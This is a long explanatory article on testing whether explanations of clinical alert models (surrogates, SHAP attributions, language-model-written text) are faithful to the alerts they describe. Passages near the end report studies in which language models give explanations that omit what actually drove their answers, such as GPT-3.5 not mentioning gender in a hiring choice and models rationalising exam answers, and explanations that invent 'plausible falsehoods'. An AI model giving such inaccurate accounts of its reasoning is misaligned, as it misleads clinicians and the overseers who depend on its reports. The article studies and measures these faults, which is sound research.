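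Only notes that contain one word without the other make it possible to tell which word the network relies on. If there are many such notes, a proxy trained on the network's outputs will make noticeable errors on them when it weights the wrong word, and training will tend to shift the weight to the right one. If there are only a few, the errors barely affect the proxy's average performance. The penalty in Wood-Doughty and colleagues' method makes this harder, because such penalties tend to keep one of two words that nearly always appear together and drop the other.

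A defender of proxies can reply that we should compare the models on altered records too. This is a good reply, and some simple algebra shows how far it goes. Let x be the actual record and x′ the same record with one input changed. If the two models' outputs differ by no more than ε on both records, then:

|[f(x) − f(x′)] − [g(x) − g(x′)]| ≤ 2ε

If the proxy's and the alert model's risks are always within 0.02 of each other, and resetting the lactate lowers the proxy's risk by 0.12, it must lower the alert model's risk by between 0.08 and 0.16. The proxy's estimate of the lactate's effect may therefore be off by up to 0.04, but the lactate did affect the alert model's risk. The same limit applies to SHAP values, which average many such changes, as long as the two models are within 0.02 of each other on every altered record used in the calculation.

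In the lactate example, the gap was 0.01 on the actual record and 0.12 after the lactate was reset, so this comparison would have revealed the mismatch.

Wood-Doughty and colleagues use only real notes and contrast their method with LIME, which explains a single prediction by altering the input many times and fitting a simple linear model to the results. Altered inputs can be unrealistic, and Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone can use LIME's reliance on them to make a discriminatory model appear harmless. These are fair reasons to avoid altered notes, but the agreement figures for the proxy then cover only notes in which related words occur together in the usual way. On such notes, two models can match for different reasons.

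The reply also depends on both models having the same inputs. The proxy for DR-CAML reads the same summaries as DR-CAML, though it loses the word order, so someone could delete a phrase and see how both models' outputs change. Deleting "grunting" from a child's notes will never change the score from pCART, which doesn't read them. Even if pCART Explainer predicted every alert correctly, this would show only that the notes contain enough information to tell which children pCART flags, not that any phrase in them was a reason for the alert.

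### How close can an imitation get?

Some alert models can be imitated perfectly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, cites a 2020 proof by Vidal and Schiffer that any boosted model or random forest can be converted into a single decision tree that gives the same output for every input. In principle, pCART could be converted this way. An explanation read from such a tree would be faithful by construction, but the tree may be too large to read.

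Readable surrogates involve a compromise, which *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) writes as choosing the g that minimises:

unfaithfulness(g) + λ × complexity(g)

A larger λ gives a simpler and less accurate copy. A copy can also fit well overall while missing groups of patients whom the original treats differently. The paper recommends reporting the share of cases with an acceptable fit and flagging the regions where the copy is unreliable, neither of which can be read from an average such as 0.805.

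Some recent surrogates have come quite close to the clinical models they imitate. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) had a language model describe clinical prediction models by sending them inputs and studying the outputs. Of the 32 models, which predicted either death or a combination of death and dependency, 24 had deliberately planted flaws. Imitation has a real advantage over learning from outcomes here, because a faithful explanation has to include the flaw. Choosing the inputs also lets the language model separate measurements that usually rise and fall together in patients.

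The surrogates built by the language model differed from the originals by an average of 0.126 in log-odds, compared with 0.186 for those built by an analyst. A difference of 0.126 would raise a risk estimate of 20% to about 22%. The match was worst for neural networks, where the average difference was 0.269, enough to raise 20% to nearly 25%. Near an alert threshold, errors of that size could change whether the surrogate would have fired. Because these differences are averages, they can't serve as ε in the inequality above, which needs a limit on the largest error.

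For the neural networks, the lowest average R² (the share of variation in the original model's output that the surrogate reproduced) was 0.923, leaving about 8% unaccounted for. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) found R² values of 0.81 to 0.95 for surrogates of essay-marking software, and advises treating the surrogates' SHAP values as a description of the part of the score that the surrogate captures. The same advice makes sense for clinical alerts, because the part the surrogate misses could well include an unusual patient whose alert has an unusual cause.

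### Imitating the score or the alert

In *X-FEMR*, Huang, Yin and colleagues (2026) imitated a much larger model trained on the records of 2.57 million patients. They used that model to predict long hospital stays and transfers to intensive care. Since a patient's history could contain thousands of events, they judged linear models too simple and trained a transformer as the surrogate. The surrogate received the same kinds of events as the original, up to the time of the prediction, and they report that it closely approximates the original's outputs.

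They trained one version on the original's probabilities and another on its yes-or-no predictions. With an alert threshold of 85, scores of 86 and 99 get the same yes-or-no label, while 84 and 86 get opposite labels. A surrogate trained on the scores therefore has much more information about how the alert model responds to each input. But it learns nothing about the rest of the alert rule, such as a pause after an earlier alert, which affects only the yes-or-no result. pCART Explainer learned only from the yes-or-no flags.

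A transformer isn't readable either, so Huang and colleagues computed SHAP values for the surrogate. The explanation can then be wrong because the surrogate differs from the original or because the SHAP values describe the surrogate poorly. The original gave outputs for any record submitted, so a team could also compute approximate SHAP values directly from those outputs. This would take more computation but avoid errors caused by differences between the surrogate and the original.

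They evaluated the explanations by calculating the share of events in them that matched clinically validated predictors, and reported a ratio of about 0.3. They present a higher ratio as a sign of better alignment with medical knowledge. The ratio measures plausibility, so a faithful surrogate could score poorly on it.

### Using the proxy to make the predictions

If a readable proxy imitates the original model very closely, a hospital could discard the original and let the proxy make the decisions. Wood-Doughty and colleagues suggest this for sceptics such as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that if we can't be sure an explanation is faithful, we can't know whether to trust the explanation or the model. With only one model left, the proxy's weights would be the actual reasons for its predictions.

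The proxy is less accurate than DR-CAML, but by how much depends on the measure. Its area under the curve for the true codes, averaged over codes, was 0.901, almost as high as DR-CAML's 0.906. But of the eight codes each model ranked most likely for a patient, 70% were correct for DR-CAML, 48% for the proxy and 55% for the logistic regression trained directly on the true codes. A hospital that wanted a readable model to list likely codes would therefore have done better with that regression than with one trained to imitate DR-CAML.

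## What if a language model writes the explanation?

Even a faithful list of attributions can be hard to use. Suppose the screen shows these reasons for a heart failure patient's score (an invented example, in log-odds):

- BUN_min 58: +0.41
- SpO2_min 84: +0.22
- INR_max 1.1: −0.09

A doctor can work out that poor kidney function and low oxygen raised the estimated risk, and that normal clotting lowered it slightly, but only if she knows the abbreviations, remembers which values are abnormal and understands log-odds. A language model can write out that conclusion for her. *NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier papers that describe SHAP output as difficult for clinicians to interpret, and adds that SHAP contains no clinical knowledge.

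There is therefore a good case for generated text. However, the language model is itself an explanation model, even if it works from the alert model's own attributions, because its output determines which reasons appear on the screen.

### What the language model receives

In the simplest arrangement, the language model receives the patient's data and the alert model's score. It can describe the patient, but it has no information about how the alert model turned the data into the score, so the reasons it gives for the score are guesses based on general medical knowledge.

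If the prompt also includes the alert model's attributions, the language model can report reasons instead of guessing them. Some systems also search a collection of guidelines for relevant passages and add them to the prompt, so that the text can explain why a particular value is worrying. This can make the text more useful, but the guidelines contain no information about the alert model.

Text based on attributions is faithful to the alert only if the attributions fit the alert model and the text fits the attributions. Either condition can fail, as the case of the woman with the raised lactate shows. Four new test orders added 0.12 to her alert score, and the lactate added only 0.01.

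Suppose the attributions come from the separate explanation model, which gives the lactate 0.12. A language model that reports them accurately will write that her risk rose because of her lactate. That text matches the attributions, but it misdescribes the alert model because the attributions do. Now suppose the attributions come from the alert model and correctly show that the test orders raised her risk. The language model may still write about the lactate, because a rising lactate sounds like a medical reason and a test order doesn't. The doctor would read much the same sentence in both cases, so to find the fault, someone has to check the attributions against the alert model and the text against the attributions.

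Neither link covers the alert rule. The clinical studies below all explain a risk score, and none involved an actual alert. A hospital could put the rule and the time of the last alert in the prompt, so that the explanation could mention, for example, that a 12-hour pause in alerts had just ended.

### Explaining a score without attributions

In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the language model receives no attributions. They used 2,353 stays, 191 of which ended in death, from eICU, a public database of American intensive care records. A boosted-tree model built with XGBoost predicted death from the first 24 hours of data with an area under the curve of 0.855.

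A small language model with three billion parameters then explained the predictions in two ways. In one, it received the patient's data and the predicted probability of death in a single prompt. In the other, a four-step pipeline, it interpreted the data, applied clinical guidelines, considered possible diagnoses and wrote the explanation. Both methods explained predictions for the same 38 patients, whom the researchers chose to cover low, intermediate and high risks. Only 14 of them had SHAP values for comparison, so the main results are based on those 14.

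To measure alignment with SHAP, Zhu and colleagues used the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = factors in both lists ÷ distinct factors in either list

One list holds the three inputs with the largest SHAP values for that patient, and the other holds the factors in the explanation. If an explanation includes three factors and one of them is also in the SHAP list, the index is 1/5, or 0.2.

| Average over 14 patients (95% interval) | Single prompt | Four-step pipeline |
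|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the top three SHAP inputs | 0.171 (0.075–0.279) | 0.077 (0.018–0.143) |
| Direction matches the predicted risk | 92.9% (78.6–100%) | 78.6% (57.1–100%) |
| Use of guidelines | 0.143 (0.071–0.238) | 0.762 (0.571–0.929) |
| Use of the patient's specific values | 0.143 (0.029–0.300) | 0.236 (0.093–0.407) |
| Plausibility | 0.671 (0.571–0.764) | 0.700 (0.557–0.843) |

Half of the single-prompt explanations named none of the top three SHAP inputs. Picking three of the study's roughly 17 measurements at random would give an average overlap of about 0.11. On this rough comparison, neither version clearly did better than chance.

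The pipeline used guidelines far more, and this difference is clear even with 14 patients. Its lower overlap with SHAP is less certain, because the intervals overlap and the index penalises long lists. For example, an explanation that names seven factors, one of them correct, scores 1/9.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the pipeline improved guideline use and readability at the bedside but did not recover the model's main drivers. They didn't measure readability directly, though, and the plausibility scores were nearly the same. All these scores came from automatic measures, not clinicians.

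A larger language model would probably match SHAP more often. The inputs that influenced the XGBoost model most overall were age, oxygen saturation, blood urea nitrogen, lactate and breathing rate, which any doctor might guess. But the explanations would match because the alert model had relied on sensible inputs. If it flagged a patient for an odd reason, the language model could not detect that and would probably give a sensible reason instead.

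Missing data make this worse. Lactate was among the most influential inputs, but 81.5% of the test records had no lactate value. XGBoost can learn from whether a value is missing, much as a model can learn from which tests a doctor orders. An explanation based on the recorded values wouldn't reveal this.

### Adding attributions and medical knowledge

NEURON, which predicts death in hospital for intensive care patients with acute heart failure, gives the language model much more information. The risk model uses 18 inputs such as age and urine output, along with inputs derived from SNOMED CT, a standard dictionary of clinical terms. Ordinary code, not the language model, uses the SHAP values to rank the inputs by their influence on the prediction and to show whether each raised or lowered the predicted risk. The language model receives this ranked list, the patient's measurements and notes,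 typical danger thresholds and related SNOMED terms.

To test the text, Chandrasekaran and colleagues calculated how much of the SHAP total it covered:

coverage = sum of |SHAP| for the main drivers that the text mentions ÷ sum of |SHAP| for all the main drivers

If four drivers have SHAP values of 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and the text leaves out the smallest, coverage is 0.45/0.50, or 0.90. Average coverage over 30 runs was 0.942.

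This figure measures the link between the text and the attributions, and it is encouraging but easy to overrate. The language model wrote from the same inputs in all 30 runs, so the result shows that it covers the drivers consistently when it repeats a task, but doesn't show whether it would do so for 30 different patients. A driver also counts as covered even if the text gets its direction wrong. On a stricter measure, which requires the correct name, value and direction, the average was 0.718.

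The coverage formula also excludes the 32 numbers that the risk model uses to represent each patient's coded diagnoses. These numbers have no individual meaning, but adding them improved the model's predictions, so they clearly influenced some scores. A text could reach 100% coverage without describing their effect to the doctor.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues separately tested the link between the attributions and the risk model. They changed random inputs and compared the change in output implied by the SHAP values with the actual change. The average squared error was 0.022, or a typical error of about 0.15. An error of that size is large if the output is a probability (15 percentage points) but much less serious if the output is in log-odds.

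They also compared the generated text with a plain written version of the SHAP values. The generated text scored 0.807 and the SHAP version 0.558. These are often the figures people want, since they seem to show that the text is easier to read, but another language model gave the ratings and no clinician took part. Each score is the average of four ratings:

| Rating by a language model | Plain SHAP text | Generated text |
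|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Help in making sense of the case | 0.270 | 0.793 |

Nearly all the improvement was in usefulness and making sense of the case. The faithfulness ratings were almost equal, and they seem unreliable. The plain version simply lists the SHAP values, so its faithfulness rating should have been close to 1. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest that variation in the SHAP values between runs may have lowered it.

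The sample text gives low oxygen as a risk factor and adds that the cause is probably pulmonary oedema, or fluid in the lungs. SHAP can show that low oxygen raised the score, but not why the patient's oxygen was low. A doctor reading the paragraph can't tell which parts describe the risk model and which are the language model's medical opinion. NEURON's full output puts the drivers, medical knowledge and notes in separate sections, but the final interpretation merges them. The prompt also instructs the language model not to mention SHAP or attributions, which makes it even harder to separate the risk model's reasons from the language model's opinion.

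### When tests are missing

Kamalov examined both links in the study of dementia prognosis. The risk model predicted whether people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. For 307 people with complete records, he hid every combination of four kinds of data: MRI scans, amyloid PET scans (which show a protein associated with Alzheimer's), spinal fluid tests and genotype. He could then restore the hidden data and see how the prediction changed.

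When a patient has no PET scan, a risk model that expects one might use the average result instead. SHAP can then attribute part of the prediction to that substituted value, which Kamalov calls *phantom attribution*. Across five ways of handling missing data, phantom attribution made up 12% to 23% of the total attribution, and 28% to 45% when all four kinds of data were missing. It was lowest when the risk model also received a flag for each missing test.

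How much credit a missing test gets depends on how the software computes SHAP. If the software fills in the average result and compares against the average patient, the missing test gets exactly zero credit because the two values are identical. When Kamalov compared against a sample of real patients, the same method gave 18% of the credit to missing tests. A low figure therefore means little unless we know which comparison the software used.

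A phantom attribution can describe the risk model correctly, because the stand-in value, or the fact that the test was missing, may have changed the prediction. An accurate sentence would be "no PET scan was available, and the stand-in value used for it raised the predicted risk". A list entry that reads "PET scan: +0.08" is misleading because a reader will naturally assume that the patient had a scan.

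Four language models then wrote 51,200 reports from these attributions, and Kamalov checked individual claims in the reports. The table gives the results for the three smaller models, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters.

| | Not told which tests were missing | Told which were missing | Template with fixed fields | Template plus automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tests that the report acknowledged | 48% | 88% | 85% | 84% |
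| Claims that used a missing test as evidence | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Correct claims about direction | 87% | 88% | 86% | 88% |
| Correct claims about whether a missing test would change the prediction | 39% | 27% | 41% | 69% |

Telling the language models what was missing solved much of the problem and took almost no extra resources. But it made another error more common. The models sometimes listed a test as missing when the patient had had it, especially in reports on patients with complete data. Kamalov's software detected this in about 0.5% of reports from models that weren't told what was missing, and in 1.0% from models that were. The template eliminated this error, probably because it had a field where the model could write "none".

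The accuracy of individual claims about direction overstates how often a whole report gets direction right. Reports from models that weren't told what was missing contained an average of 8.8 claims about whether a factor raised or lowered the risk. Although 87% of these claims were correct, 57% of the reports contained at least one error.

Faults in the attributions also carried over into the text. Kamalov reports that a rise in phantom attribution from 0% to 100% doubled the odds that a claim would use a missing test as evidence. By his estimate, a rise from 10% to 40% would increase the odds by about a quarter.

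Claims about missing tests were often wrong because the prompt didn't show how the risk model would respond to the results. The smaller models wrote in 71% of their claims that a missing test would change the assessment, but restoring the data moved the prediction by 10 percentage points or more in only 26% of these cases. The fourth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, usually wrote instead that the test wouldn't matter. When it wrote ordinary prose, only 17% of its claims were correct, or 6% if the prompt named the missing tests.

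As in the eICU study, the language models had to guess how another model worked. To check their claims, software restored the hidden result, ran the risk model again, and compared the new prediction with the claim. It returned any wrong claim for correction. This raised accuracy to 69% for the smaller models and 99.9% for Sonnet 5.5. A hospital couldn't do exactly the same, because it doesn't have the result of a test that nobody has done. It could run the model on a range of possible results, but the explanation would then have to be less definite.

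### How the text goes wrong

A language model's explanation of one loan decision contains most of the typical errors. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, asked a language model with 2.7 billion parameters to explain a credit model's decisions. A 34-year-old who earned $92,000 wanted to borrow $92,000 for a venture, and the credit model estimated a 94% chance of default. The size of the loan was by far the largest driver, but the explanation never mentioned it. It attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and plans for the money, although all three had lowered the estimate. Age appeared in the applicant's profile but wasn't among the four drivers that the language model was supposed to explain.

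This single case can't show how common such errors are. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reports error rates for five language models, which each explained 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education. The models gave the correct direction for most factors, ranging from 98.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 71.2% for GPT-4o mini. All five reported at least 92.9% of values correctly, and they got the order of importance right for 72.5% to 92.4% of factors.

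In 86% of the direction errors, the text gave a factor in the person's favour as a reason for the decision against them. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these *plausible falsehoods*. In the education data, two models generated text telling students with no failed classes that they had struggled in the past, because all the main factors were favourable and the decision seemed to need a reason. GPT-4o mini also made a systematic error, reversing the effect of having one to five years of work experience in 37 of 39 cases, apparently reflecting an assumption that more experience is better.

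This is a serious problem for clinical alerts because a language model is most likely to "correct" the attributions when the alert model has used data in a medically odd way. In Google's study, a ventilated patient's normal tidal volume was associated with a high risk of death. If an alert model had used that pattern, a language model might well describe the normal value as reassuring, or leave it out. The doctor then could not discover that the alert depended on how a colleague had set the ventilator.

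Stronger language models make far fewer of these errors. In the dementia study, when three smaller models wrote reports to a template, the smallest got the direction right in 74% of its claims about direction and the largest in 92%. Sonnet 5.5 got the direction wrong in only two of 4,228 claims across all its reports in the checked sample. However, the judges were other Claude models, and Van den Bulck and colleagues warn that language models tend to favour text from their own family, so an independent check would be useful. Still, the best models probably report a short list of attributions quite reliably. That may not be true of the small models that hospitals run on their own computers to protect patients' data.

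### Automatic checkers

Software can catch many of these errors by comparing the text with the attributions and the patient's record.

| Error | Example | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed direction | Income "raised" the risk when its attribution was negative | Compare the direction in the text with the sign of the attribution |
| Omitted driver | No mention of the size of the loan | Look for the largest attribution in the text |
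| Invented factor | Age, which was not among the four drivers | Look up every factor in the list supplied |
| Wrong value | A patient "receiving dobutamine" who was not on the drug | Compare each value with the record |
| Wrong order | The text presents a minor factor as the most important | Compare the order with the sizes of the attributions |

Pratama and Tseng propose the checks for direction, omitted drivers and invented factors, and note that all three would have caught errors in the loan explanation. Chandrasekaran and colleagues saw the dobutamine error in some runs with a small language model, even though the prompt explained how the record marked drugs the patient wasn't receiving.

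*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a system that also corrects the text. One language model writes an explanation of the four most important factors. A second model, which doesn't see the SHAP values, reads the explanation and fills in a table with each factor's rank, direction and value. Ordinary code compares this table with the real SHAP table and lists the mismatches. The first model then revises the text, and the process repeats.

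They tested this on 100 predictions from five datasets, including one on diabetes and one on stroke. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, the number of explanations containing an error fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. More elaborate versions did worse. When another component gave the writer detailed instructions on how to fix each error, 8 or 9 faulty explanations remained. Adding a component to make the prose flow better lowered the accuracy of the ranking on four of the five datasets, so smooth prose may conflict somewhat with the correct order of importance.

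The same checker found the errors and counted those left, so any error it couldn't detect would have remained without affecting the score. He and Martens considered missed errors rare, citing an earlier study that had found none. Van den Bulck and colleagues used a similar checker, compared its readings with 100 explanations by hand, and found that it had read 94 entirely correctly.

The dementia study shows that a checker can fail badly on freer text. In a sample of reports, Kamalov's rule-based checker found 120 claims about direction or ranking, while a language model acting as judge found 8,615 about direction alone. A physician confirmed at least one wrong direction or false statement about the patient in 27 of 50 reports, and the checker had flagged none of them. The reports often expressed direction through a heading or the layout of a list, so no single sentence stated it. By the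 checker's count, the automatic corrections had made the claims about direction almost perfect, but the judge found no clear improvement.

It therefore helps if the text is written so that software can check it. An explanation that lists four factors in order, with the direction of each, is much easier to verify than a flowing summary. Hospitals also need a fallback for text that keeps failing these checks. In the dementia study, 10% of the smaller models' reports still hadn't passed every check after three rounds. Pratama and Tseng recommend replacing such text with a fixed template, which would be dull to read but would report the attributions correctly.

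All these checks for direction, order and missing or invented factors assume that the attributions are correct, and He and Martens explicitly assume that SHAP is completely faithful to the model. In the credit study, though, SHAP and LIME shared only one of their top three features, so text that passes the checks against one method could fail them against the other. The assumption is even less safe when the attributions come from a separate explanation model. For the woman with the raised lactate, a checker using that model's attributions would approve the sentence about her lactate. If the language model mentioned the four test orders, which were the real reason for the alert, the checker would flag them as an invented factor and send the text back for correction.

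## How can faithfulness be tested across two models?

Automatic checkers for generated text don't test whether the attributions are correct, so someone still has to check the attributions against the alert model. Four kinds of test can help by checking whether the two models agree, whether they rely on the same inputs, whether the inputs named in the explanation affect the alert, and whether the explanation helps a reader predict the alert model's output. Testing for agreement requires the least access to the alert model but provides the least information about the reasons for an alert.

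In the formulas below, f is the alert model's output and g is the explanation model's.

### Agreement on flagged patients

Overall agreement can be high even if the explanation model misses every alert, so the useful figure covers only the patients whose alerts need explaining:

agreement on alerts = alerts for which g also satisfies the alert rule ÷ all alerts

A hospital should calculate agreement separately for true and false alarms. Suppose 20 of 100 alerts are true and 80 are false, and an explanation model trained on patients' outcomes satisfies the rule for 18 of the true alarms and 24 of the false ones. Agreement is then 90% for patients who deteriorated (the true alarms), 30% for false alarms, and 42% overall. This pattern is likely with such a model, but a team that tested only on patients who deteriorated would report 90%.

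The team should also check how often the explanation model would flag patients who had no alert. If it would flag 40% of them, its 42% agreement with the alerts is barely better than chance. If the alert rule requires a rise in risk, the team should also compare how much risk rose in each model.

This test needs only a log of alerts and the explanation model's output for the same records. However, a team can't run it on an explanation model that produces no risk estimate, such as a language model that only writes text. The test also can't detect when the two models produce the same output for different reasons, as in the case of the woman with the raised lactate.

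### Do the two models rely on the same inputs?

A stricter test compares the two models' attributions. Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, a master's thesis at the University of Hamburg, developed one for systems that answer questions about images with one network and write explanations with another. It uses cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ aᵢeᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σeᵢ²)

Here aᵢ is the attribution of input i in the alert model, and eᵢ is its attribution in the explanation model. The result is 1 if the attributions are in the same proportions, 0 if they have nothing in common and −1 if they are exactly opposed. For the woman with the raised lactate, the alert model's attributions are 0.12 for the test orders and 0.01 for the lactate, while the explanation model's are 0 and 0.12. The similarity is 0.08, so this test detects the mismatch that agreement missed.

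Ambsdorf argues that similarity is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. If the explanation model consistently relies on inputs that the other model ignores, it cannot be modelling the other model. But two models can rely on the same input and use it differently. In Ambsdorf's counterexample, both models receive two numbers and ignore the first. One outputs the second number, and the other outputs 1 or −1 depending on whether the second number is zero.

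In a clinical version, one model raises the risk when potassium is above 5.5, and another raises it when potassium is either above 5.5 or below 3.5. Their attributions can be identical for a patient with a potassium of 6.5, but a reader who learned the second model's rule would wrongly expect the first model to raise an alert at 3.0. Ambsdorf conjectures that such coincidences become implausible if attributions stay similar over many complex cases. That seems reasonable, but he offers no proof.

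The argument that similarity is necessary also assumes that the attributions are reliable and that both models receive the same inputs, but pCART and its explainer receive different ones. Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the attributions, so it could be 1 even if the explanation model's predicted risk had barely risen.

Ambsdorf tried the measure on e-UG, a system in which the explaining network normally receives the question, the predicted answer and the answering network's internal features. He retrained it with some of these inputs removed, expecting the explanations to be most faithful when they depended entirely on the internal features. The table gives the average similarity for the text inputs, converted from his 0-to-1 scale back to cosines. It also gives METEOR scores, which measure how closely the explanations resemble human-written ones.

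| What the explaining network received | Similarity, e-SNLI-VE | Similarity, VQA-X | METEOR, e-SNLI-VE | METEOR, VQA-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features, answer and question | 0.05 | 0.27 | 19.2 | 20.6 |
| Features only | 0.29 | −0.03 | 19.4 | 20.7 |
| Answer and question only | −0.10 | 0.20 | 19.2 | 21.6 |

The results were what he expected on e-SNLI-VE, where the task is to judge whether a picture supports a sentence, but the opposite on VQA-X, a set of questions about pictures. For the image inputs, similarity on e-SNLI-VE was close to zero for every version. So we can't tell from this experiment whether the measure tracks faithfulness well.

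The METEOR scores, which measure text quality, are more informative for decoupled alerts. They did not fall when the explaining network was cut off from the answering network's features, even though its explanations could then only be guesses from the question and answer. Anyone judging the system by these scores would not have noticed the missing connection.

### The deletion test

Agreement and similarity compare the models with each other. A deletion test checks the explanation directly against the alert model, by resetting the inputs it names and running the alert model again. Two numbers summarise the result. ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for models that highlight text, popularised them under the names comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If S is the set of inputs in the explanation:

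comprehensiveness = f(full record) − f(record with S reset)

sufficiency gap = f(full record) − f(record with everything except S reset)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the real reasons lowers the risk, and a sufficiency gap near zero, because the real reasons are enough to produce the risk by themselves. For the woman with the raised lactate, whose risk was 0.25:

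| Explanation | Named inputs reset | Comprehensiveness | Only named inputs kept | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lactate rose" | 0.24, fires | 0.01 | 0.13, does not fire | 0.12 |
| "Four new tests ordered" | 0.13, does not fire | 0.12 | 0.24, fires | 0.01 |

Running the same test on the explanation model would have given "lactate rose" a perfect score, because that model's output falls from 0.24 to 0.12 without the lactate. A supplier could report this score in good faith, but it would be irrelevant to the alert.

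Both comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap are needed because either can mislead alone. Suppose an alert model gives the same risk, 0.25, to patients with a fever, low blood pressure or both. For a patient with both, resetting the temperature doesn't change the risk, so an explanation that names only the fever has a comprehensiveness of zero. Its sufficiency gap is also zero, so the fever was enough to trigger the alert, but the explanation left out another sufficient reason. If the model instead raises the risk only when a patient is both breathing fast and on more oxygen, an explanation that names only the breathing has high comprehensiveness and a large sufficiency gap, because the fast breathing was necessary but had no effect without the oxygen.

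The test has to use the real alert rule as well as the score. If alerts fire at 0.20 or above, for example, a drop from 0.50 to 0.40 leaves the alert in place, while a drop from 0.21 to 0.19 removes it. A team should also report the share of alerts that stop firing when the inputs named in the explanation are reset.

Testing explanations needs extra care when the alert rule depends on a rise in risk. Suppose the rule requires a risk of at least 0.2 and a 1.5-fold rise, and a man's risk has gone from 0.20 at rounds to 0.30 now. His coma score, which has been low for years, adds 0.10 at both times. If we reset it throughout his record, his risk goes from 0.10 to 0.20 and the alert still fires. If we reset it only in the latest data, his risk stays at 0.20 and the alert disappears, so a long-standing condition looks like the reason for a new alert. Resetting each input to its value at rounds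 avoids this, because his coma score hasn't changed since then. If the rule includes a pause after each alert, the test also needs the time of the last alert.

Finally, the team should compare the result with chance. If an explanation names three inputs, they should also reset three others, because an alert that only just crossed the threshold may disappear whichever three they reset.

Ambsdorf ran a deletion test across two models, removing the inputs that most influenced the explaining network from what the answering network received. He averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of inputs. Across individual examples, these scores had almost no correlation with attribution similarity (below 0.2 in every case), so a hospital can't infer a good result on one test from a good result on the other. For text inputs, the explaining network without access to the internal features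 had the smallest sufficiency gap on both datasets. This result may be valid, because an explanation can name the right inputs without any link between the models, just as a doctor might guess correctly why an alert fired. But without a link, there is less reason to expect the next explanation to be right.

The deletion test is probably the better of the two for a clinical alert, because it tests the reasons shown on the screen and doesn't depend on either model's attributions being correct.

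### Deletion tests on medical exam questions

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, used deletion to test language models' explanations of their own answers. Six models answered 150 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, and each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed each concept from the question and asked again:

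score = cited concepts whose removal changed the answer ÷ all cited concepts

In one question, a newborn had a cleft palate, a small jaw and a heart defect. GPT-4o mini answered that tests would show low parathyroid hormone and cited five concepts. Removing the facial features left the answer unchanged, but removing the heart defect changed it. Three of the five concepts passed, giving a score of 0.6.

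Across all models and questions, only 23.3% of cited concepts changed the answer when removed. The rate was lowest for symptoms (19.2%) and highest for anatomical findings (31.8%). The score was lower for correct answers (0.212) than for wrong ones (0.398), which Bolla and colleagues call a correctness paradox. They suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and rationalise those answers afterwards.

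The 23.3% figure is good evidence that a concept in a fluent explanation often isn't needed for the answer. It is weaker evidence that the explanations are unfaithful, because exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis. If any three of five findings would identify a disease, removing one will not change the answer, even if the model used all five. Easy questions probably have more spare clues, and the model probably answers them correctly more often, which could produce the correctness paradox without any rationalisation. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that redundant clues can lower the score.

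Chance could also affect the comparison between models. The score was lower when a model answered more consistently (a correlation of −0.466). An inconsistent model may change its answer even if nothing is removed, so some changes that follow a removal may be due to chance, yet they would still count in favour of its explanation. The study doesn't report how often answers changed after the removal of a concept the model had not cited, which would have helped to separate chance from the effect of removing a cited concept.

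In one comparison, pairs of models gave the same answer 81.2% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. But when one model answered the same question repeatedly, its lists of cited concepts overlapped by only about 3% to 14%. Much of the apparent disagreement between models may therefore come from variation in wording or in which concepts a model happens to list. A comparison between an alert model and an explanation model needs a similar baseline, such as the overlap between two runs of the same explainer.

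Testing a clinical alert model avoids some of these problems. Most such models always give the same record the same numerical score, so a team can measure a drop of 0.03, which would be too small to change a multiple-choice answer.

### Looking for what the explanation left out

Deleting only the inputs an explanation mentions can't identify an important input it omits. A large sufficiency gap shows that something is missing, but not what. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests every concept in a question, whether or not the explanation mentions it.

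In the paper's opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job. It picked the woman in 74% of trials. When the applicants' genders were swapped and nothing else was changed, it picked the applicant now described as a woman in 70%. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and personality but never gender.

To measure this kind of gap, Matton and colleagues calculate two numbers for each concept. One is how much the distribution of the model's answers shifts when the concept changes, and the other is how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two:

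faithfulness = correlation(effect of each concept on the answers, how often explanations cite it)

On medical questions, the method found misleading claims about which evidence had influenced the answers.

The method adapts easily to two models, as long as the effects come from the alert model and the citations from the explainer. For the woman with the raised lactate, the explanation cited the lactate, which had a small effect, and omitted the test orders, which had a large one, so the correlation is −1. But with only two inputs, the correlation is always −1 or 1 unless there is a tie. Even with ten inputs it can vary a lot by chance, which is why Matton and colleagues pool information across many questions. A hospital could do the same across many alerts, which would also show which kinds of input the explanations tend to omit.

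### Can a reader predict the next alert?

A good explanation should also let a reader predict what the alert model would do with a slightly different patient. If the screen shows that a rise in lactate triggered the alert, the reader should be able to expect no alert without that rise.

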